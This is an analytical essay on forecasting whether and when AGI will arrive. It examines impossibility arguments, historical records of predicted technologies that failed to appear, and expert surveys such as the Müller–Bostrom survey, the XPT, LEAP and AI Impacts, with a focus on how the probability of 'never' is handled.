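Today's language models hold long conversations on almost any subject, but whether this refutes the argument depends on what "emulate" means. If it means conversing well enough to do a person's job, the models are strong evidence that programs can do much of what the argument rules out. They don't refute the stronger claim that no model can reproduce human dialogue in full, but AGI may not require that, because a system might do people's work without being a complete copy of a person.

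In *Why machines do not understand*, Landgrebe and Smith (2023) compare a machine's imitation of the mind to a weather forecast, which reproduces the weather only in part. They also claim that machines will never have a will or consciousness because mathematics can't model either. Test scores from 2025 and 2026 aren't evidence for or against that claim. But the Forecasting Research Institute's definition of AGI doesn't require a will or consciousness, so AGI could still arrive even if the claim is true.

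*Why machines will still not rule the world* (Landgrebe and Smith, October 2026) addresses two common replies. The theoretical reply rests partly on the universal approximation theorems, which show that a large enough neural network can approximate any continuous function over a bounded range. It also uses the Church–Turing–Deutsch principle, which holds that a universal computer can simulate any physical process, including a brain. Landgrebe and Smith argue that the appeal to this principle has serious problems. Even if both parts of the reply are correct, they show only that a suitable network or simulation could exist, not that training would find the network or that anyone could measure a brain well enough to simulate it.

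The other reply is that benchmark scores are rising rapidly. Landgrebe and Smith answer that some systems were trained on test material, that some tests are badly built, and that developers optimize for the tests. These are good reasons to distrust particular scores, but they don't show that AGI is impossible. In May 2026 METR reported that a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model succeeded 80% of the time on software tasks that take human experts about three hours. This is stronger evidence about long, well-defined tasks than about the open-ended and "non-ergodic" settings the argument now depends on, where past averages may be a poor guide to the future. But people work in such settings without a complete model of them, so Landgrebe and Smith need to explain why machines would require one.

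Iris van Rooij and colleagues make a different argument, that learning human-like behavior from examples would take too much computation. *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* (2024), a reply to them, sets out the problem. A learner receives examples of situations and suitable behaviors, and must find a reasonably short algorithm, A, that beats random choice:

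Pr[A(s) ∈ B_s] ≥ |B_s|/|B| + ε(n)

Here s is a situation, B_s is the set of behaviors suitable in it, B is the set of all behaviors, and n is the size of the problem. The margin ε(n) may shrink as n grows, but no faster than some power of 1/n. Van Rooij and colleagues claim that a fast method for this would also solve Perfect-vs-Chance, a problem already known to be intractable, meaning the work it takes grows too quickly for any practical method.

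The algorithm only has to beat chance by a small margin. Language models predict human text far better than chance, which suggests that at least this kind of human behavior isn't one of the hard cases. This doesn't refute the theorem, because a problem can be intractable in general but manageable for the examples people actually produce. The theorem matters for AGI only if human behavior as a whole is one of the hard cases, and even then it wouldn't rule out building AGI by a method other than learning from examples.

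An older argument starts from Gödel's proof that any consistent formal system capable of basic arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable. The philosopher J. R. Lucas argued in 1961 that a person can see that such a statement is true, so no machine can be an adequate model of the mind. *Foundations of Artificial Intelligence Frameworks* (2025) replies that an artificial mind could use a computer without being identical to the computer's formal system. *A Non-Formulable Theorem* (2026) accepts the simpler reply that human reasoning is also finite, so it has the same limits if we model it as a formal system. Recent AI results are not evidence for or against Lucas's premise that people can escape those limits. But few if any jobs require escaping them, so a machine could probably do the work of professionals even if Lucas was right.

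These arguments don't establish that AGI is impossible, but a forecaster may still give impossibility some probability, as Davidson did. If the forecaster puts 10% on impossibility and applies the original race to the other 90%, the never share is 0.10 + 0.90 × 0.111, or 20%. If 25 years then pass with neither AGI nor a blocker, the probability of impossibility rises to 23% and the never share to 32%. The never share rises only because impossibility has become more likely, since the chance that a blocker comes first if AGI is possible is still 11.1%.

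### Forecasts that assume nothing gets in the way

Many published dates leave out blockers because forecasters are asked to ignore them. The forecasting group Sentinel, for example, asked when superintelligence would arrive if there were no catastrophe and no slowdown by governments or developers. Its aggregate estimate ran from 2028 to 2050, with a median of 2039. Some researchers similarly ask people to assume that science continues without major disruption.

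The answer to such a question can look deceptively close to a full forecast. In the race between AGI at 4% a year and a blocker at 0.5%, the median wait for AGI is 18.4 years. Setting the blocker's hazard to zero shortens the median by only about a year, to 17.3 years, but cuts the chance that AGI is never built from 11.1% to zero.

Assuming that no blocker exists is also different from assuming that AGI arrives before a blocker does. Under the second assumption, the median wait is 15.4 years, and arrivals tend to be early because AGI that would have come late is more likely to be blocked. Question writers should say which assumption they mean.

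A forecaster who adds the blockers back also has to decide whether their hazards are related to AGI's. For example, governments might be more likely to impose a ban when AGI seems close. Past records can't fully settle how the two are related because, as Sanyal notes, they usually show only which event came first and when. If a blocker came first, the record doesn't show when the other event would have happened.

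### When "never" can be observed

Waiting alone can't confirm that something will never happen, but sometimes an observable event rules it out. For example, if a novelist dies before writing the last book of a trilogy, observers know immediately that the novelist will never finish it.

Records of closed opportunities make it much easier to estimate the never share, the fraction of cases in which the event never happens. Suppose many independent cases each have annual hazards of 4% for the event and 0.5% for a visible, permanent blocker. After 74 years, 14.3% have not had the event. From that figure alone, the never share could be anything from zero to 14.3%. But if observers can see that a blocker has ended 10.7% of the cases and only 3.6% remain open, the never share must lie between 10.7% and 14.3%, a range that narrows each year as more cases close.

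We can score forecasters on such questions too. If the blocker arrives at time t, the log score is ln[h₂(t)·Q(t)], the logarithm of the probability density the forecast gave to a blocker at that time. A forecaster who answered many questions about unfinished novels could therefore build a track record at estimating the chance of "never" within a few decades.

We are unlikely to learn so clearly that AGI will never be built. A ban can collapse, interest can return, and experts can find a mistake in a proof that AGI is impossible. Human extinction would permanently prevent AGI, but nobody would be left to record the result.

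## How often do predicted technologies fail to arrive, and "impossible" ones arrive?

Arguments about blockers and impossibility show what a forecaster has to estimate, but they don't supply the numbers. We might get those from history if we could find a base rate, the share of comparable predictions that never come true. Researchers have scored thousands of old technology forecasts, but most checked whether a technology arrived on time, and they usually gave a late technology the same mark as one that will never exist.

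### What the reviews counted

In 1967 Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener of the Hudson Institute, an American research group, listed 100 innovations that they thought very likely by 2000. Albright (2002), in *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?*, had a panel grade whether the forecasts were good and timely. According to *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from "The Year 2000"* (Muehlhauser, 2016), eight experts rated each forecast from 1 ("Bingo") to 5 ("What?"), with 3 for "Not Yet" and 4 for "Oops". About 45% of the forecasts had an average rating of 2 or lower, which counted as accurate.

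This scale does separate late forecasts from wrong ones, but averaging the ratings mixes them again. If four judges gave a forecast 1 and four gave it 5, its average would be 3, the same as if all eight had chosen "Not Yet". One of the four worst-rated forecasts was that nuclear explosives would be used for excavation, mining and similar purposes. The Soviet Union did use them this way from the 1960s to the 1980s, then stopped. So a low rating can also mean that people tried something and gave it up.

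*Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (Kott and Perconti, 2018) got a much better result. Ten US Army scientists rated 81 forecasts for 2020 from 0 (not true at all) to 1 (entirely true), and the average was 0.76. The forecasts came from five sources, mostly from the 1990s and including a novel. The test was fairly lenient, since a qualified prototype anywhere in the world was enough. The paper also came out before 2020, so some of the failures still had time to come true.

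Fifteen of the 81 forecasts scored below one half. But Kott and Perconti judged that at least 72 of the 81 concerned promising areas of active research, so at least six of those 15 did too. A few of the 81 predicted that something would not arrive, such as laser weapons on ground or air platforms. For those, a low score would mean that the technology had arrived.

Arb Research, a forecasting consultancy, scored predictions from the nonfiction of three science fiction writers, Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein. Of the predictions that looked at least 30 years ahead, 171 were right, 218 were wrong and 69 were ambiguous or near misses, according to Karnofsky's *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine*. Excluding that last group, 44% were right overall, with individual rates from 32% for Heinlein to 47% for Clarke.

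According to Spicer's *Automating Arb's Big Three Report*, Arb's scale had only those three grades, with none for "not yet". Most of the predictions had no clear date, and for those Arb generally assumed the author's average time horizon. A prediction that something would happen eventually could therefore fail by missing a deadline its author never set. The grades are also partly a matter of opinion. When Spicer used a language model to rescore an article by Asimov, the model agreed with Arb on seven of the ten predictions that both had picked out.

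*Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (Mullins, 2018) was stricter about dates. It counted a forecast as a success only if the event came within 30% of the forecast period on either side of the predicted date, so a 20-year forecast could be off by up to six years. Of 128 technology forecasts, 47 (37%) succeeded. The other 63% includes events that came early or late, so it doesn't estimate the share that never happened. Mullins recorded separately whether each event had happened at all, but the success rates count all failures together.

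### Thirty percent that did not shrink

The closest thing to a measurement of how many predicted technologies never arrive comes from Japan. Every five years since 1971, the government has asked panels of experts which technologies to expect over the next 30 years. *Have Past Foresight exercises been able to correctly indicate future directions?* (Yokoo, 2011) reports how later experts graded the five surveys from 1971 to 1992, which covered 4,320 topics. They marked topics as fully, partially or not realized, but did not compare predicted dates with actual ones. About 70% of the topics had been at least partially realized.

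Older surveys had a higher share of fully realized topics, but the unrealized 30% did not shrink with age. Yokoo infers that these topics either can't be realized within several decades or no longer serve a purpose. The pattern resembles a flattened survival curve, although it is weaker evidence because each survey covered different topics. If later surveys covered easier topics, the unrealized share could look constant across surveys even if it was shrinking over time within each one.

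Technical problems were the most common reason for failure, followed in some fields by cost. For the 1987 and 1992 surveys, experts blamed the arrival of an alternative technology for about 30% of the unrealized topics. Since about 30% of all topics were unrealized, alternatives had replaced about 9% of the total. For example, the 1992 panel expected an international network based on ISDN, a digital telephone standard, by 2004, but the internet has left little reason to build one.

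Even that case depends on the question's wording. If the topic had been automatic data connections between almost all countries, it would have counted as a success because of the internet. AGI is usually defined by what a system can do, not how it works, so a new method that achieved AGI would count as its arrival rather than replace it.

Counting partial success reverses the trend across Delphi surveys. *Study about the realization rate of the Delphi survey* (2011) compares how many topics from each survey had been realized about 20 years later. The share fully realized fell from 28% in the first survey to 10% in the fifth, while the share at least partly realized rose slightly, from 64% to 68%.

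Other topics remain unresolved for decades. The 1992 panel expected that a treatment to prevent cancer from spreading would exist by 2007. When the government asked again in 2009, experts expected the technique by 2023 and general clinical use by 2032. Yokoo notes that the expected date had moved later in every survey. Counting each failed forecast separately would count one technology several times, and nothing in the record shows that it will never arrive.

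The reviews agree that forecasts about information technology did better than those in several other fields, which might matter for AGI. In Japan, information technology forecasts had a high rate of full realization, while those about transport and energy did badly. Kott and Perconti found an average of 0.87 for forecasts about sensing, computing and communication, and 0.65 for weapons, vehicles and protection. They also report that about 80% of Kahn and Wiener's forecasts on computers and communications were correct, compared with less than half in the other fields. Albright attributes this to the long, visible trends of rising performance and falling cost that computing already had in 1967. This is a reason to trust forecasts that extend such trends, but it helps with AGI only if the same trends lead all the way there, which is disputed.

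### Five technologies people are still waiting for

Commercial fusion power is the best-known example of a predicted technology that has not arrived. In 1955 the Indian physicist Homi Bhabha predicted that people would learn to control the release of fusion energy within two decades. Clarke wrote in 1960 that one could imagine factories running on cheap thermonuclear power, perhaps before the end of the century. Karnofsky lists this as an incorrect prediction about 2010. In December 2022 an experiment at the National Ignition Facility in California released 3.15 megajoules of fusion energy from 2.05 megajoules of laser light, though the lasers drew around 300 megajoules from the grid. As of late 2026, no fusion plant sells electricity. Helion, a private company, agreed in 2023 to supply Microsoft with fusion power from 2028.

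Whether flying cars have arrived depends on the definition. The Aerocar, a car with detachable wings, first flew in 1949, but only a handful were built. Mullins therefore counts as realized a forecast that flying cars would exist by 2010, but not one that they would be commonplace by then. Asimov predicted in 1964 that by 2014 ground vehicles would increasingly travel a foot or two above the surface, which they don't. In 2023 China certified a small pilotless passenger aircraft that takes off vertically but can't drive on a road. Almost nobody commutes by air in 2026.

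The main obstacles to human cloning may be legal and ethical. James Watson, who co-discovered the structure of DNA, wrote in 1971 that a cloned human would most likely be born within 20 to 50 years, a period that ended in 2021. Cloning of other mammals came sooner than experts expected. Early in 1997, just before scientists announced the birth of Dolly the sheep, the Japanese panel predicted that livestock cloning would be possible in 2015. Chinese researchers reported cloned monkeys in 2018. A company called Clonaid claimed to have cloned a human in 2002 but never produced evidence, and there has been no verified case since. Many countries ban human cloning, so the delay is weak evidence about whether it is possible.

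In 1964, Isaac Asimov imagined that people would be telephoning colonies on the Moon by 2014. Nobody has yet settled permanently off Earth. Crews have lived on the International Space Station continuously since November 2000, but they stay for months and depend on supplies from Earth. This counts as living in space only under a loose definition. A self-sufficient town on Mars might still be built, even if it takes centuries.

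Concorde carried airline passengers at supersonic speed from 1976 to 2003. In the 1960s, American officials had expected airlines to need about 500 supersonic airliners by 1990, but only 14 Concordes entered airline service. After they retired, many people assumed supersonic travel would not return. The American company Boom flew a small supersonic test aircraft in January 2025, but as of late 2026 no airline offers supersonic flights.

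Fusion and supersonic flight have attracted new investment after long periods of doubt, though neither is in commercial use yet. Electric cars, which were common in American cities around 1900, had nearly disappeared by the 1930s but made up more than a fifth of new cars sold worldwide in 2024. In 1950, decades of evidence would have supported a forecast that they would never return.

### What the famous doubters claimed

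Collections of failed predictions usually include Lord Kelvin's statement that heavier-than-air flying machines are impossible, generally without citing a source. In a letter of December 1896, Kelvin wrote that he had "not the smallest molecule of faith in aerial navigation other than ballooning". He strongly doubted that it would work, but didn't claim to have shown that it was impossible. He went further in a 1902 newspaper interview, predicting that no aeroplane would ever be practically successful.

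A *New York Times* editorial of October 9, 1903 suggested that mathematicians and mechanics might need between one million and ten million years to build a working flying machine. The Wright brothers flew 69 days later. A score for the probability of "never" would not have penalized the editorial, because it predicted an extremely late arrival rather than none.

Ernest Rutherford, who had discovered the atomic nucleus, made a different kind of mistake when he dismissed nuclear energy because one method of releasing it was inefficient. In September 1933 he told a meeting in Leicester that anyone who looked for a source of power in the transformation of atoms was "talking moonshine", as *The Times* reported the next day. He was discussing experiments in which physicists fired particles at atoms, and most of the particles missed, so the process used far more energy than it released. Rutherford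 was right about that process, but his argument did not rule out methods that nobody had yet found. Enrico Fermi's team in Chicago demonstrated one in 1942 by running the first controlled chain reaction, in which each splitting nucleus releases neutrons that split others.

Some critics of space travel said it was physically impossible, and others said nobody would pay for it. In January 1920 *The New York Times* mocked the rocket pioneer Robert Goddard for thinking that a rocket could work in a vacuum, where it would have nothing to push against. The objection was wrong because a rocket moves forward by throwing its exhaust backward. The paper printed a correction in July 1969, while Apollo 11 was on its way to the Moon. Richard Woolley, Britain's Astronomer Royal, called space travel "utter bilge" in January 1956. According to *Time* magazine's report at the time, his reason was that nobody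 would ever put up the money, though people often quote the remark as a scientific verdict. The Soviet government did put up the money, and Sputnik went into orbit 21 months after his remark.

A prediction of "never" can already be wrong when it is published. According to the Big Issue, a British magazine, Asimov's short story in which nobody would ever climb Mount Everest came out seven months after Edmund Hillary and Tenzing Norgay reached the top.

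### Claims of impossibility that have held

People rarely collect the cases in which doubters were right, because they make dull stories. Perpetual motion machines are one example. In 1775 the Paris Academy of Sciences announced that it would stop examining proposals for them. Inventors have kept submitting designs to patent offices ever since, and none has worked. The Academy made its decision decades before physicists formulated the law of conservation of energy, which explains why such machines fail.

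The Academy also refused to consider solutions to three ancient geometry problems: doubling a cube, trisecting any angle and squaring a circle using only a compass and an unmarked straightedge. Mathematicians later proved that all three are impossible, the first two in 1837 and the last in 1882. Unlike Rutherford's warning, these results are permanent, but they depend just as much on the method. Adding two marks to the straightedge makes it possible to trisect any angle. Similarly, a proof that AGI is impossible by one particular route would not rule out other routes.

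Some predictions that a technology will never arrive are graded as correct before anyone can know whether they are. Arb gave that grade to Heinlein's prediction that there would be no time travel, but Karnofsky doubts that such predictions deserve much credit. Physicists have good reasons to think Heinlein was right, and the lack of a time machine so far adds very little evidence.

### One small sample, many never shares

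Nine of these cases show how much the answer depends on how we count. Heavier-than-air flight, nuclear energy, space travel and supersonic passenger service have all arrived. Commercial fusion, everyday flying cars, human cloning and settlement beyond Earth have not, and perpetual motion is ruled out. The table gives the share of cases that never arrive under three ways of treating "not yet", first for these nine cases and then after small changes to the definitions or the sample.

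| Sample | "Not yet" counted as never | "Not yet" left open | "Not yet" left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| The nine cases | 56% | 11% to 56% | 20% |
| Any flying car counts as arrival | 44% | 11% to 44% | 17% |
| Supersonic service must exist today | 67% | 11% to 67% | 25% |
| Perpetual motion removed | 50% | 0% to 50% | 0% |
| Three geometry problems added | 67% | 33% to 67% | 50% |

Only the middle treatment reflects what is known, because any technology that has not arrived but has not been ruled out is censored, meaning that it may still arrive. That treatment gives a range rather than a single number. Counting "not yet" as "never" assumes that no late technology will ever arrive, which would have been wrong about electric cars.

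Leaving out the open cases removes the ones that might turn out to be never. A case is settled as soon as the technology arrives, but it usually stays open forever if the technology will never come. If nothing on the list is known to be impossible, as perpetual motion is, this method gives a never share of zero however many of the technologies have failed to appear. The 20% in the first row matches forecaster A's never share only because the sample happens to contain one impossible machine and four successes.

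Larger lists give a more reliable range, but it is still wide. If we count the forecasts that failed Albright's test as not having arrived, the share of Kahn and Wiener's list that will never arrive is between zero and about 55%. For the Japanese topics, it is between zero and about 30%, or between 9% and 30% if no one ever returns to the topics that other technologies replaced. These upper limits are useful against the claim that most predicted technologies never arrive, but they don't help a forecaster choose between 2% and 20%.

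The way these cases were selected also biases the results. The Japanese experts chose topics that they considered important and feasible within about 30 years, so impossible ideas were less likely to get onto the list. Books of bad predictions have the opposite bias, because they collect cases where experts said "never" and were wrong. The fusion and flying car cases are famous because they are late. Kott and Perconti point out that reviews of this kind also leave out technologies that arrived without anyone having forecast them. A random sample of everything that people have seriously tried to build would avoid most of these biases, but nobody kept the necessary record of abandoned projects.

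A forecaster would also have to decide which past cases AGI resembles. Birds showed that something heavier than air could fly, and the Sun showed that fusion could release energy, but perpetual motion machines have no natural precedent. Human brains already do what AGI would have to do, so AGI belongs with flight and fusion unless brains work in a way that no machine can copy. This is a reason to assign a low probability to AGI being impossible. It is a much weaker reason to rule out AGI being permanently prevented, because identical twins are natural clones, yet laws may still keep anyone from ever cloning a human in a laboratory.

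## What do experts say when asked whether AGI will ever come?

Past predictions leave a wide range for the chance that AGI never arrives, so people often ask experts instead. What they learn depends heavily on the kind of question they ask. Forecaster A gives a 20% chance that AGI never arrives and, if it does arrive, expects it after 25 years on average. The table shows how A would answer four common kinds of survey question and what each answer reveals about that 20%.

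| Question | A's answer | What it shows about A's never share |
|---|---|---|
| By what year is AGI 10%, 50% and 90% likely, or never? | 2029, 2050, never | Between 10% and 50% |
| How likely is AGI within 10, 20 and 40 years? | 26%, 44%, 64% | At most 36% |
| Will AGI come before 2100, after 2100 or never? | Before 2100 | Almost nothing |
| How likely is AGI before 2100, and if it comes by then, when? | 76%, 2042 | At most 24% |

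Only the first question shows that A gives "never" any weight at all.

### A "never" box beside the date

Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, used the first kind of question. In 2012 and 2013 they wrote to 549 people from four groups: participants in a conference on the philosophy of AI, participants in two conferences on AGI, members of the Greek AI association, and the 100 most cited authors in the field. Of these, 170 replied. Müller and Bostrom asked about machines that match or beat an ordinary person in most professions, and told respondents to assume that science continues without major disruption. For each of the three probabilities, respondents chose a year up to 5000 or ticked "never".

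| Probability | Median year | Ticked "never" |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2022 | 2 people (1.2%) |
| 50% | 2040 | 7 people (4.1%) |
| 90% | 2075 | 28 people (16.5%) |

Someone who ticks "never" at 90% means that their probability never reaches 90%, so they see at least a 10% chance that such machines will never exist. They may still think the machines will probably arrive eventually. Most of the 28 did, because they gave a date for 50%.

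Together, the three rows put the group's average never share between 4% and 18%, assuming that everyone who ticked "never" at one level also ticked it at the higher ones, and that everyone else gave a date. On those assumptions, 142 people had never shares of 10% or less, 21 were between 10% and 50%, five were between 50% and 90%, and two were at 90% or more. Respondents had to assume there would be no major disruptions, so the range leaves out catastrophes and perhaps bans.

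Müller and Bostrom left the "never" answers out of their medians and averages. This hardly affects the 50% date, because only seven people answered "never" for it. For the 90% date, 28 people did. Counting their answers as later than any year would move the median from the middle of the dated answers to about 60% of the way through them, which would probably be later than 2075. It would also make the average, published as 2183, infinite.

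The same survey also asked which research approaches might contribute most to such machines, and 17.8% of respondents, or about 30 people, chose "No method will ever contribute to this aim". Yet only seven ticked "never" for the 50% date. Most of those 30 must therefore have left that date blank or given one despite having just said that no method would help to bring such machines about.

Some people who would have answered "never" may not have replied at all. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a well-known critic of AI, refused to take part and called the questionnaire biased and a waste of time. People who took AGI seriously as a goal were also more likely to reply. The response rate was 65% among participants in the AGI conferences and 10% in the Greek association. Müller and Bostrom pressed 28 people who hadn't replied and got three more answers. These gave no sign that non-respondents expected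 later dates, but three answers are too few to settle the question.

### When each person picks one answer

In 2006, organizers of a conference at Dartmouth College marking fifty years of AI research polled the audience. Müller and Bostrom published some of the results. Of 123 people, 50 (41%) said that machines would never be able to simulate learning and every other aspect of human intelligence, and another 50 said this would take more than 50 years.

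That 41% is ten times the 4.1% who ticked "never" in the later survey when asked for the year by which the chance would reach 50%, but the questions were very different. A machine could do most people's jobs without simulating every aspect of their intelligence. In the earlier poll, only 14% said that we would never understand the brain's architecture well enough to create a machine simulation of human thought. The word "every" may explain much of the gap between 14% and 41%.

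The computer scientist Oren Etzioni put a similar choice to fellows of AAAI, a professional association for AI researchers, but asked about superintelligence. According to AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey*, 80 people answered. None expected it within ten years, 7.5% chose 10 to 25 years, 67.5% chose more than 25 years, and 25% chose "never". (AI Impacts is a research group that runs its own surveys of AI researchers.)

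That 25% is the share of fellows who chose "never", not the probability that AGI will never come. If all 80 fellows had shared forecaster A's view, which gives "never" a 20% chance, none would have chosen it. If a quarter of them had given "never" a 55% chance and the rest had given it no chance, 25% might have chosen it, but the average probability would have been only about 14%.

Secondhand reports can also make an answer sound more certain than it was. AIMultiple's *When will singularity happen?* (2024) describes a 2019 survey of 32 AI experts in which 21% predicted that the singularity would never occur. The original report, *When Will We Reach the Singularity?* by the market research company Emerj, says that 21% thought it "unlikely to ever occur". Someone who gave it a 40% chance could call it unlikely without believing that it would never happen. The survey question was also about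 the singularity, an event in which computers surpass human intelligence with profound consequences for society, and AGI could arrive without causing one.

The sample was also small. The 21% was probably six people out of 29, since all of Emerj's percentages fit 29 answers and no whole number out of 32 rounds to 21%. Even if those 29 people had been a random sample of AI researchers, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 10% to 38%.

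### Probabilities by fixed years

In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), in which 169 forecasters gave probabilities that events would happen by set dates. The group included 89 experts and 80 superforecasters, who have strong records on short-range questions. They discussed their forecasts in teams for months. One question was whether Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who co-wrote the survey above, would affirm that AGI exists. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*, by Hadshar, gives the median answers.

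| Chance that Bostrom affirms AGI | Superforecasters | All experts | AI experts only |
|---|---|---|---|
| By 2030 | 1% | 3% | 9% |
| By 2050 | 20.5% | 45.5% | 46% |
| By 2100 | 74.8% | 85% | 87% |
| Number answering | 27–32 | 12–15 | 5 |

The superforecasters therefore gave a 25% chance, and the experts 15%, that Bostrom would not affirm by 2100 that AGI exists. Those figures are upper limits on the probability that AGI never comes, because they include cases where it arrives later, such as in 2130. They might also include AGI that arrives in 2090, since Bostrom was born in 1973 and may not live to affirm it. A question that depends on one person's judgment needs a rule for what happens if that person dies first.

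After the tournament, the institute asked forecasters directly for the probability of AGI by 2070, which it defined mainly as cheap AI that can fully replace human labor. The median superforecaster said 13%. A straight line between the superforecasters' earlier answers for 2050 and 2100 would give about 42% for 2070. The comparison isn't exact, because the follow-up question had more respondents (78 superforecasters) and used a different test for AGI. But Hadshar found that forecasters were inconsistent within the follow-up survey too. About 26% of superforecasters put the probability of AGI by 2070 at 50% or more, while 38% agreed or strongly agreed that it would arise within the next 50 years.

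The tournament also asked for dates for a weaker milestone, a single system that could pass a two-hour adversarial Turing test and three other tests. The superforecasters' median answers were 2035 for a 5% chance that it would have happened by then, 2060 for a 50% chance and 2120 for a 95% chance. Someone who gives 2120 as the 95% date has at most 5% left for "never". The superforecasters may well have thought that this milestone was almost certain and AGI was not, but asking for a 95% date also makes it awkward for forecasters to give "never" more than 5%.

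According to the forum post *Even after GPT-4, AI researchers forecasted a 50% chance of ...*, another group of superforecasters, at the company Good Judgment, gave a lower estimate in the same year. They put the chance of AGI by 2100 at 60%, which leaves 40% for later or never. They also used a different definition of AGI.

### First whether, then when

In the most recent of these surveys, conducted between April 20 and May 11, 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute put two questions to its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which includes AI scientists, people in industry, policy researchers and economists, along with superforecasters. The first was how likely it is that more than half of the panel will agree, before 2100, that AGI exists. The second was in which year this will happen if it does.

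To count as AGI, a commercially available system had to outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in each mainly non-physical occupation, within the limit on running costs. If even one of these occupations could not be automated to this standard, AGI in this sense would not arrive.

The median expert gave the 80% chance and the year 2050 mentioned earlier. Superforecasters also gave 80%, but their median year was 2047.

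The table gives the experts' median answers about timing. Multiplying them by 80% gives a rough forecast without the condition.

| Date | Chance given agreement before 2100 | Chance without that condition |
|---|---|---|
| By 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| By 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| By 2065 | 75% | 60% |
| Before 2100 | 100% | 80% |

The plain median is therefore later than the 2050 in the institute's headline. For superforecasters, 2047 is likewise the date of a 40% chance.

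These products need not match any actual expert's view. Suppose three experts give AGI a 95%, 80% and 60% chance of coming before 2100. If it does come by then, they think the chance that it comes by 2050 is 50%, 70% and 20%. The medians are 80% and 50%, which multiply to 40%. But multiplying each expert's two answers gives chances of AGI by 2050 of 47.5%, 56% and 12%, with a median of 47.5%. If the second expert had instead answered 20% to the second question and the third expert 60%, the median answer to each question would be the same, but the median chance of AGI by 2050 would be 36%. The institute could avoid this problem by multiplying each person's two answers before taking the median.

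The remaining 20% is the chance of no agreement before 2100. How much of it belongs to agreement after 2100 and how much to never depends on how the curve is extended. An exponential tail through the points for 2050, 2065 and 2100 levels off at about 88%, which would leave 8% for agreement after 2100 and 12% for never. But nobody on the panel chose an exponential tail, and a slower one through the same points would eventually reach 100%, leaving nothing for never.

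The question is also about what panelists will agree on, which is different from whether AGI will exist. The blogger titotal criticized this kind of question in an earlier LEAP survey, which asked what percentage of panelists would, in 2030, describe AI progress as "rapid". The institute first reported the average answer, 23%, as the chance of rapid progress, and later corrected the wording. As titotal points out, someone could give rapid progress a 23% chance but think the panel would recognize it 90% of the time if it happened and wrongly announce it 20% of the time if it didn't. That person would put the chance of the panel saying "rapid" at 36%.

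The 2026 question does ask for the probability that a majority will agree, so it doesn't confuse a share of votes with a chance. But AGI arriving is still different from a panel agreeing that it has, and the difference matters especially for people who think AGI will never come. A philosopher who thought that machines could never have real intelligence might still see a 50% chance that most panelists will one day say they do. The survey would record that person as giving AGI even odds. Conversely, someone could be sure that AGI will come by 2080 but doubt that most of the panel would agree that it had met such a strict test in every occupation.

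One of the institute's researchers defends the approach by saying that it lets organizers score and reward accurate answers. This helps with questions about 2030, when the panel can vote, but much less with questions about 2100. Asking both what people believe and what they expect the panel to say, as titotal suggests, would add only one question.

Comparing superforecasters in the two surveys suggests that they now expect AGI much sooner but are only slightly more confident that it will come at all. In 2022 they gave a 25% chance that Bostrom would not affirm AGI by 2100. If he did affirm it by then, linear interpolation between their answers gives a median year of about 2066. In 2026 they gave a 20% chance of no agreement by 2100, with a median year of 2047 if agreement comes. The comparison is rough because the two groups and definitions differ.

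### How fitting a curve removes "never"

The largest surveys of AI researchers come from AI Impacts. Its 2023 survey had 2,778 participants and asked about two milestones: machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people, and machines that can do every occupation better and more cheaply than people. Half the respondents gave the number of years until each milestone would be 10%, 50% and 90% likely, and the other half gave the probability of reaching it within set numbers of years. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) summarises the raw answers.

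| Answer | All tasks | All occupations |
|---|---|---|
| Years until 50% likely, median | 20 | 70 |
| Chance within 20 years, median | 30% | 2% |
| Chance within a longer period, median | 50% (40 years) | 10% (50 years) |
| Years until 90% likely, median | 50 | 100 |
| Years until 90% likely, average | 457,000 | about 1 million |

The published median dates were 2047 for automating all tasks and 2116 for automating all occupations, even though the two milestones should arrive at about the same time, since an occupation is a collection of tasks. Asking for probabilities instead of years also produced later forecasts. The median respondent who gave years thought that automating all tasks was 50% likely within 20 years, while the median respondent who gave probabilities thought it was 30% likely by then.

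The averages in the last row are so large because of a few huge answers. If 999 people wrote 100 years and one wrote a billion, the average would be about a million years. Respondents typed their answers into text fields, so a billion years might be a literal forecast, a joke or a way of writing "never". Adamczewski's account of the analysis doesn't mention a separate code for "never".

AI Impacts fitted a gamma distribution to each person's three numbers, then averaged the curves with equal weight. A gamma distribution's cumulative probability always rises towards 100% over time, so the fitting removes any probability a person gave to AGI never arriving before the curves are averaged. Forecaster A would have told the survey that AGI was 26% likely within 10 years, 44% within 20 and 64% within 40. The best-fitting gamma distribution closely matches those answers, at 27%, 43% and 64%, but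 is higher than A's forecast for later dates. It gives an 83% chance of AGI by 2100, where A says 76%, and 99% within 200 years, where A says 80%.

The gamma distribution cannot always fit all three of a respondent's answers. Adamczewski found that the worst fits match two answers and miss the third, which is always the one for 10% or 90%. One respondent gave 150 years for a 90% chance, but the fitted curve gave 99.98% by then, cutting the person's remaining doubt from 10% to 0.02%. The 90% answer reveals the most about how likely a respondent thinks it is that AGI will never come, because someone who puts that chance above 10% has no date they can honestly give.

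Adamczewski replaced the gamma distribution with flexible curves that pass through all three answers and found that the combined forecast hardly changed. Other standard distributions also made little difference. This suggests that the choice of curve matters little within the range of dates people were asked about. It doesn't show whether allowing for the possibility that AGI never comes would matter, because all of these curves assume that it eventually will. A fair test would include a curve that can level off below 100%. Respondents would also need to be asked where it should level off, since three answers about the next few decades don't determine that.

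The effect may already be visible in the results for occupations. With gamma curves and averaged probabilities, the combined forecast reaches 50% in 2110 but doesn't reach 80% until 2843. Adamczewski notes that most of the fitted curves are near 100% by 2500, but a minority are much lower and hold the average down. If some of the people behind those low curves meant that full automation might never happen, a combined curve that allowed for this could level off below 80%, and the 2843 date would result only from forcing everyone's curve to reach 100%.

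### Combining people who disagree about "never"

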